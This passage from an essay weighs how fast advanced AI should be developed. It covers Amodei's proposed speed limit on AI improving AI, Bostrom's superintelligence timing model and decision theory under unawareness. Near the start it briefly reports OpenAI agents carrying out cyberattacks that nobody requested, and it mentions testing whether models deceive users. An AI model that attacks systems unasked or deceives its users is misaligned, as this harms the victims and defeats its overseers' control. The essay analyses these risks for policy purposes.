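Amodei called for a slowdown himself in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then so weak, he argued, that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks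 that nobody had asked for. He also thought more time for public debate would be good.

His plan of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced AI:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- control over the pace of the whole field

Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could make substantially longer.

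Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, though no law requires it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), it has also postponed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, as VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before building AI beyond an agreed level of intelligence. This limit could last a week or ten years, depending on how hard the proof was.

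### What a wait of 90 days could reveal

In 90 days, a company can test, for example, whether a model deceives its users or helps with cyberattacks, and outside evaluators can check the results. Most social effects take much longer to appear. Companionship chatbots have been on sale for years, and researchers still cannot tell whether they make people lonelier. Anthropic's 14 days also start when training ends, which may be before the public can use the model.

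A treatment for ageing shows how large the gap is. Suppose it makes the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every 8, and 10,000 men start taking it at 60. After 90 days, their risk of dying would be only about 1 per cent lower than that of untreated men. About two dozen men in each group would have died by then, so nobody could detect the difference by counting deaths. After ten years the risk would be about a third lower, which is easy to detect, but it would still be too early to see how the treatment affected careers, inheritance or how long rulers stay in power.

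In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how much time Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add over several generations of models. If people could still stop AI for another six generations, six waits would give them 84 extra days, which he finds absurdly little. He compares Amodei to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

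The same calculation for the proposed law is more favourable to Amodei. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two he asked for in September. The true gain would probably be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models during each wait, and Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many.

Even the full 18-month wait would do little to help people keep up with social change. If a century of progress took 11.5 years instead of 10, it would still be almost nine times as fast as normal. The wait also applies only to using AI to improve AI, so a company could use its newest model for research on ageing from the first day. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more for social effects than the initial 60 to 90 days. To use that power well, the agency would need someone to collect early signs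 of social problems.

### Objections to slowing down

Slowing down delays the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and some people will die of diseases that faster progress would have cured in time. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This is one reason he opposes a complete pause, and another is that he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that rules without an international agreement could give an advantage to the countries that ignore them. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

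David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large AI companies can easily absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would be far too high for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use. Supporters of regulation can share this concern. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

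This objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and risk assessments could cost a small company almost as much as a large one. But the waiting period would mainly restrict whichever company had the most capable model, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. A law that covered only the most advanced models would also spare the small models that Sacks has in mind. But it would not address the risks those models carry, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

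Sacks would rather rely on product liability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies could slow down voluntarily, and courts would make them pay for harm their products caused. This could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, where a particular patient is harmed and can show why, but it would do little about most of the effects on the lists. If AI companions lowered the birth rate over thirty years, for example, nobody would have an obvious claim for damages.

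The proposals may also fail for political reasons. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. The companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in March 2025 that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could make the fastest period more manageable. If researchers find many of the possible improvements in AI software now, fewer will remain for AI to discover in a sudden burst later. The same progress would then be spread over a longer period, and people would have more time to use good AI advice before the hardest problems arrived. The suggestion is weaker if, as Amodei wrote in September 2026, AI has already started to speed up its own development, because faster research would then add to the acceleration he wants to limit.

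## Longer life as a reason to build advanced AI sooner

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of avoidable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept in return for much longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die during the operation but will also die without it. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play stays alive.

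### The 97 per cent limit

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, so it takes six rolls on average to get one. In the same way, someone with a constant yearly risk of 0.0007 would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. About half of people would die within the first thousand years, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and about 12 per cent would live past 3,000.

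Without superintelligence, Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Suppose that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability x and otherwise give everyone 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

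People alive today would therefore live longer on average even if the launch had a 96 per cent chance of killing them all. The exact life expectancy assumed hardly affects this result. Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", and a life expectancy of only 400 years would still give a limit of 90 per cent.

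The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard before superintelligence and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch is then worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people had left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent. So the argument is much stronger if AI can lengthen life by centuries than if it can add only a few decades.

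### Waiting for safer AI

People could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, but the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is g, the risk falls at a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), so a starting risk of p₀ becomes p₀·e^(−rt) after t years. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

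(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The top of this fraction is the harm from waiting, measured as the extra chance of dying in a year without the new medicine. The bottom grows with the speed of safety research, so people should wait for a lower risk if research is faster. If researchers cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch when the risk is about 19 per cent. The risk would take 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50 per cent.

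| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die. If the risk falls by 99 per cent a year, one year is enough to remove nearly all of it. The longest waits come at rates in between, when research lowers the risk fast enough to justify waiting but takes many years to remove most of it. High starting risks lengthen the wait further. One reader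 who reran the model found that, for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14 years but his formula gives 31.

### Counting distant years for less

Some decision-makers give less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The value of a life with a constant hazard m then falls from 1/m to 1/(m + 0.03). An expected remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 years (1/0.055), and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33 (1/0.0307). Bostrom does not give a discounted version of the 97 per cent limit, but from these figures it works out at about 44 per cent (1 − 18.2/32.6).

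Discounting can also lengthen the best wait by decades. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better than life today, because impatient people want that better life sooner. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year today, the discounted limit rises from 44 to 72 per cent.

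Extra years may also be worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he includes a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, the limit falls from 72 per cent to about 61 per cent.

On a more extreme version of this idea, years beyond about seventy add nothing to the value of a life. Bostrom concedes that this would make the best launch date significantly later, but he rejects the idea. He thinks people see little value in great age mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, many very old people want to keep living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health.

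### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away. Research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, at a rate of 70 per cent a year for nearly four months once the system exists, and by 25 per cent over the next year, before progress slows again. The first 16 months or so with the system would nearly halve the risk, while the following five years would cut what was left by less than a quarter.

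If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If people could also speed up the earlier stage, they should skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Skipping the five years would leave a 26 per cent risk of extinction at launch, compared with 20 per cent on the slower route. The faster route can still look attractive because fewer people die while they wait. At the model's 2.5 per cent yearly risk of death, the average person has a 72 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch on the fast route, compared with 68 per cent on the slow one.

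But an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is far too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, whereas 170,000 a day is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. The model assumes a constant death rate, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many deaths early, since most people alive today will die decades from now. At a rate of 0.75 per cent, the slow route becomes the better one, with a 76 per cent chance of survival compared with 73 per cent for the faster one. In the earlier table, the wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year would rise from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but Bostrom's shortest waits still depend partly on the assumption of a constant rate.

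The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old man has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, so he has much more to lose from a delay than a student does. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain most from an early launch. He argues that the launch should come sooner if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

### Why people might risk more for longer life than for wealth

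Economists usually count the benefits of AI as faster growth, which leads to much greater caution than counting longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction, and that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are, a year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of each later year of life. The risk reduces that value by 1 per cent of 6, or 0.06, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more,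 so the same risk takes away more. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10 and the risk takes away 0.1, as much as growth adds, so they should switch the AI off. By then they are about 55 times as rich and have taken a 33 per cent risk of extinction.

Now suppose that extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today. This value also starts at 6, but it can never rise above 7. People should then run the AI for only about four and a half years and accept a total risk of about 4 per cent. Even unlimited wealth, delivered at once, would justify a risk of no more than 1 in 7. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that when consumption loses value this quickly, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare tolerates very little risk of extinction, however fast the economy grows.

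Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Someone already rich gains little from more wealth, but a second 40 years of life could be worth about as much as the first. If AI halved a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of death and made nobody richer, average remaining life would double from 40 to 80 years. The acceptable risk would be 50 per cent, or about 23 per cent with a discount rate of 3 per cent. Both are well above the 1 in 7 that unlimited wealth would justify.

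Because life is worth so much, people also have good reason to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, more than average yearly output per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, society could be justified in spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

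In Bostrom's timing model, spending more on safety research could make the launch both earlier and safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent, and extra money makes it fall by half each year instead of by a tenth. The best time to wait before launch would then shrink from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 per cent to about 3. So people who want to live to see the new medicine have a strong reason to support safety research.

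### Later generations

Bostrom's calculations are based on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who could have lived later. Suppose humanity could last another million years at its present size. A ten-year delay would lose at most 1/100,000 of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

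Even modest concern for later generations can greatly change the best time to launch. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also ran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait for existing people alone is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent after 8 months.

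The same reader noticed that a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone counts the same in the 97 per cent calculation as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. For anyone who cares about later generations, the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the roughly 250 million survivors of the plan could still have descendants.

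Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. That difference is small if a company knows the risk and launches the AI anyway, since it would be endangering everyone without asking them.

Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom's formula justifies such a gamble when the chance of success is above about 3 per cent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of living 1,400 years would not be enough, because it is worth 1.4 years on average, much less than the 40 years people would be giving up. But if several generations in a row had gambled at odds only slightly better than 3 per cent, humanity would almost certainly have died out.

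### What people want, and who decides

Existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit pointed out in the discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had considered concern for family and thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want an earlier one to save his parents. He did not analyze the wish for the world to survive, which he left to future work. That is a serious gap even on a person-affecting view, because people alive now have this wish.

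Nobody knows how strong the wish for longer life is. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. A reader who defended Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. But people with that view could still refuse to risk extinction for a longer life. A better test would ask people about the trade itself, at several levels of risk.

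Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The comparison with surgery supports him, since a surgeon may not operate merely because it would raise the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that someone can analyse the tradeoffs to inform a decision without claiming the right to make it.

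Bostrom writes that his paper does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. Attempts to slow it down could go wrong, for example if a short pause turned into a permanent ban, or if computers kept improving during the pause and caused a more dangerous leap when it ended. In the online discussion, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

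The paper says that it adopts the person-affecting view, and Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that politicians and AI companies will remember the advice to hurry and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom accepted that people might quote the paper this way. This concern about how people will use the paper is fair, but it does not show that the calculations are wrong.

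### Longer life without superintelligence

The argument for hurrying is much weaker if people can get longer lives in some other way, or expect to soon. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. They might then do best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. They would face five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it, which adds up to about the same risk as waiting nine and a half years does now.

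Bostrom does not expect this to happen soon, because new medicines need long trials and take time to reach most of the world. He thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates at first, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Even if mortality fell to the level he expects after superintelligence, he finds that the best pause would become only moderately longer at a discount rate of 3 per cent. It could become very long at a lower rate if the risk from AI was still high.

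One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely longer life is without superintelligence. The omission matters because the two do not have to arrive together. Less capable AI might speed up research on ageing, and the waiting period Amodei proposed would not stop companies from using their newest models for that research. Governments could therefore try to slow the race to superintelligence while paying for faster medical research. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to improve a later launch for existing people.

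### Effects the model leaves out

In Bostrom's model, launching advanced AI either kills people or gives them long lives at least as good as today's. The model omits fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which one reader considered a likely result of getting AI safety almost right. It also omits milder social effects, such as those of a population that hardly ages.

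Such effects could still enter his formula through the quality of life after the launch. If an unforeseen effect made each year half as good as a year today, the 97 per cent limit would fall only to 94 per cent, because 1,400 years at half quality are still worth much more than 40 years at today's quality. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, however, the long life would be worth about 16 years and the ordinary life about 18, so the launch would be a mistake even if it carried no risk of extinction.

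Unforeseen effects could also reduce the 1,400-year life expectancy. That figure holds only if everyone stays as safe as young adults in rich countries are now, and no country has kept its young adults that safe for even a century. If wars or other disasters killed an average of 1 per cent of people a year, life expectancy would be about 93 years and the limit would be 57 per cent.

In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers learn about some dangers during the wait by repeatedly testing a finished system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. People launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. But these tests, like a 90-day wait, would miss social effects that take decades to appear. People could learn more about these effects by introducing AI in stages, for example in medicine first, as long as they could still stop between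 stages.

Some unforeseen effects would probably be good. In Bostrom's basic model, the value of a successful launch rises in proportion to the average quality of life after it, so good and bad surprises of the same size and probability would cancel out and leave the limit unchanged. To check whether they do cancel out, someone would have to estimate the average value of effects nobody has thought of.

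## The view that effects nobody has conceived cannot be weighed

To find the expected value of an action, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the method works only if the person has listed every outcome that matters. Some philosophers therefore doubt that anyone can use it to judge actions whose most important effects may be ones nobody has thought of.

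### Why the list has to be complete

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She is 90 per cent sure it will. Suppose getting rid of the cactus has a value of 100 and a failed attempt has a value of −20. Releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, so she should release it.

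But she has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Suppose this has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would have a value of −1,000. The other two probabilities shrink to 81 and 9 per cent, and the expected value falls to 81 − 1.8 − 100, or about −21. Her arithmetic was correct, but she had left out a possible outcome. Australia faced a similar decision in the 1920s. The moth destroyed the cactus, but some of the country's other attempts to control pests with imported species ended badly.

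Unawareness means not having conceived of some of the possible outcomes of a decision. Leaving an outcome out of a calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Ordinary learning cannot correct this mistake, because new evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. Early industrialists could not have considered global warming, since they lacked the science to imagine it. Steele and Stefánsson also count forgetting a familiar possibility as unawareness, as when someone chooses a career without thinking about health.

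Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn a conclusion about what to do, such as the risk that the moth becomes a pest. Many missing considerations are not crucial in this sense. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the main alternative was imported coal, and nobody involved was thinking about climate change. Considering it would only have strengthened the case for hydropower. But until people discover a missing consideration, they cannot tell whether it would support their decision or reverse it.

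### When good and bad surprises cancel out

Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the actual good and bad effects of an action almost never cancel out, although the expected ones often do. Many people assume they can ignore unknown effects because they think the good and bad ones will cancel out.

Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other pedestrians and drivers by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child later that day. Even a tiny delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, with a different life and different descendants. The effects of the good deed therefore grow over the centuries. Suppose each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others. On average, the total will be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects, 80 after 10,000, and 800 after a million. The value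 of helping one old lady is soon tiny by comparison, and nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out better than not helping.

But she might still be right to expect good from it. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could not helping her. Since the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value between the two actions is just the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

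This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which is that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle because it can produce contradictory probabilities. For example, the chance that an unseen book with a plain cover is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle has limits. People rightly use it for a coin they know nothing about, and doctors rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials. She thinks the two stories about the dictator match so exactly that the principle clearly applies.

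She calls such cases simple. A case is complex if there are specific reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action will tend to be better, other specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is giving people bednets to prevent malaria, which saves children's lives but also affects the size of the population. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) reports that some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, enough to offset the lives saved. Others find a smaller drop in births, so that the population grows. More people could mean more inventions, but also more damage to the environment. Nothing guarantees that these arguments are equally strong, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

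DiGiovanni, in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, points out that each newly discovered effect of AI is evidence about the effects nobody has named yet. If the next five effects that people notice are all harmful, they should expect more harm from the rest. This is a reason to doubt that unnamed effects are a simple case, in which nobody can have a specific reason to expect an effect to be good or bad.

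There are also general reasons to expect unforeseen effects to be good, and others to expect them to be bad. People tend to keep inventions that turn out well and abandon those that turn out badly, so over time the surprises that last should be mostly good. But laws, customs and institutions have adapted to the world as it is, and a large unplanned change is more likely to disrupt them than to improve them. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these reasons are not symmetrical, so the effects of AI that nobody has conceived are probably a complex case too.

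### Longer life as a complex case

Giving a 70-year-old another healthy century has an obvious direct benefit, as saving a child does. The later effects on society are much harder to judge. People who expect to be alive in 2500 would have a personal reason to prevent nuclear war, and a scientist could build on two centuries of experience. But a dictator could stay in power for just as long, and famous scientists could hold back new ideas. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence. A dictator's longer rule has no exact counterpart in a world without the treatment, so the principle of indifference does not help us weigh these effects.

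On the impersonal view, the later effects could easily outweigh the direct ones. If humanity could last another million years at its present size, an extra century of life for everyone alive today would matter only as much as a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of losing that future. Nobody can estimate the effect of longer lives on that chance so precisely, or even say whether they would raise or lower it. Mogensen makes the same point about charities, whose effect on the risk of extinction is far smaller but could still outweigh the lives they save.

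The problem is less serious on the person-affecting view, because the direct gain is a much larger share of what is at stake. But it does not disappear, since someone who lives for 1,000 years will experience effects that would otherwise fall on distant descendants. If lives are longer, people therefore need to think further ahead even if they care only about those who already exist.

### Changing probabilities after a discovery

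When people discover a new outcome, they have to revise their probabilities to include it. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. The new outcome gets some probability v, and each old probability is multiplied by 1 − v, so the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a health minister is deciding whether to offer everyone a new treatment for ageing. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the treatment failing, 0.3 to it adding a few decades of life and 0.2 to it adding centuries. Then a biologist points out a fourth possibility, that the treatment works for thirty years and then causes a fatal disease. If the minister assigns this 0.2, the other three fall to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. Failure is still two and a half times as likely as a gain of centuries. If she later learns that the fatal disease is impossible,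 ordinary Bayesian updating takes her back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which explains the rule's name.

But nothing in the rule tells her to choose 0.2. The table shows how much this matters, using invented values for each outcome.

| Result of the treatment | Value | Before the discovery | New outcome at 0.1 | New outcome at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | −1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| It adds a few decades | +5 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
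| It adds centuries | +10 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| It works at first, then kills | −20 | not on the list | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Expected value** | | **3** | **0.7** | **−1.6** |

She should offer the treatment if the new outcome's probability is below about 13 per cent, and withhold it otherwise. The rule gives the same ratios in both cases, so it cannot settle her decision.

The ratios should sometimes change. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests they may be planning a surprise party for him. This new possibility also explains what he saw, so an affair now seems less likely compared with an ordinary friendship. Similarly, the minister may realise that a gain of centuries requires the treatment to stay safe for centuries,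 while a gain of a few decades does not. She should then lower the probability of centuries by more than that of decades.

Others have tried to extend or repair the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out outcomes that previously seemed possible. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that people must work out how a discovery changes their list before they choose the new probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about the original probabilities might not keep the ratios the same. All of these rules apply after a discovery, but people have to make decisions about AI before they discover most of its effects.

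### Adding "something else" to the list

People who know their list of outcomes is incomplete can add a catch-all, "something else", which needs a probability and a value like any other outcome. The probability is easier to estimate because past experience can help. If most major technologies have had a large effect that nobody expected, AI probably will too. Steele and Stefánsson note that people can often recognise situations in which they are likely to have missed something, such as the first use of a new technology.

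The value is harder to estimate, because "something else" could be almost anything. Suppose the minister gives it a probability of 0.2, and her three original outcomes still have an average value of 3. The treatment then has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × V, where V is the average value of the surprises. She should offer it if V is above −12. But if surprises can be as good as +1,000 or as bad as −1,000, a very slight lean towards the bad ones would change her decision. For example, a 51 per cent chance of −1,000 and a 49 per cent chance of +1,000 make V −20, and she has no way to tell whether the chance of a bad surprise is 51 per cent or 49 per cent.

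Steele and Stefánsson apply this to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might think the plan worthwhile under every outcome she can name, but still reject it because she fears one she cannot name. Her caution is consistent with maximising expected value if she gives the catch-all for unforeseen outcomes a low enough value. Another policy-maker with the same information could give it a higher value and approve the plan. We can use the theory to work out what each of them must believe about surprises, but not to decide which of them is right.

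Effects nobody has conceived matter less when two policies are similar, because only the difference between the policies counts. Pension ages of 70 and 71 would probably lead to much the same surprises. Speeding AI up and slowing it down could lead to very different ones, so anyone comparing these policies cannot leave such effects out.

### Suspending judgement

An impartial altruist wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces ordinary expected value with a version that includes the outcomes people are unaware of. He argues that nobody can estimate this value precisely enough to compare one strategy with another. He also sees no reason to trust that people's intuitions about which strategy is better overall, however strong, properly account for the effects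 they are unaware of. On this view, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer a faster or a slower route to advanced AI.

This does not mean that the two routes are equally good. If they were, any small extra benefit, such as saving one more life, would be enough to make the faster route better. When the comparison is indeterminate, one more life would not settle it. Greaves makes a similar distinction with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. Most people would simply pick one, but they find it much harder to pick when they suspect that one option is far better and cannot tell which.

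The argument may apply to too many decisions. Greaves notes that people face complex cases all the time, such as choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, and that governments face them when they raise taxes or go to war. Few people think they have no reason to choose one way or the other in such cases. Someone who could never decide would seem to have a psychological problem rather than an unusually good understanding of probability.

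DiGiovanni could reply that most people choose a job for its effects on themselves and their families over a few decades, not for its effects on everyone for all time. But this reply also limits his conclusion, because doctors have duties to their patients, and governments to their citizens, whether or not anyone can calculate the total effect on the distant future. A government could still fund research on ageing for the sake of people who are ill now. The argument therefore threatens the impersonal case for slowing AI down more than it does ordinary medical reasons for wanting longer lives.

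A more direct reply is that people should use their best guess. Greaves considers the view that a rational person always settles on a definite probability, however weak the evidence, and then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Two people may reach different answers, but each has a reason to act. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats complex cases as ones where the best guess is fragile, meaning more thought or evidence could easily change it. A fragile guess is a good reason to do more research, but people can still act on it when they have to decide.

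### Many permissible actions

Someone who cannot settle on one probability can use a range. A civil servant might think that the chance of AI's surprises being mostly bad is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent, with no reason to prefer any figure in that range. Mogensen explores a rule for such cases called maximality. Under this rule, a person should prefer one action to another only if it has a higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. An action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on all of them.

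He applies the rule to two charities. One grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 per wish, and the other distributes bednets, saving a child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life seems clearly better, but on some reasonable assignments of probabilities, the later effects of the bednets are bad enough to reverse the ranking, so the rule allows a donor to give to either charity.

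Maximality still rules out some choices. The table gives invented expected values for three AI policies, depending on how a person assesses the surprises.

| Policy | Surprises mostly good | Surprises mixed | Surprises mostly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | +8 | +2 | −10 |
| Slow down | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Slow down and study the effects | +4 | +4 | +2 |

Slowing down without studying the effects is impermissible, because the third policy is better in every column. Speeding up is permissible, because it does best in the first column. So people can use the rule to decide how to carry out a slowdown well, but not whether to have one.

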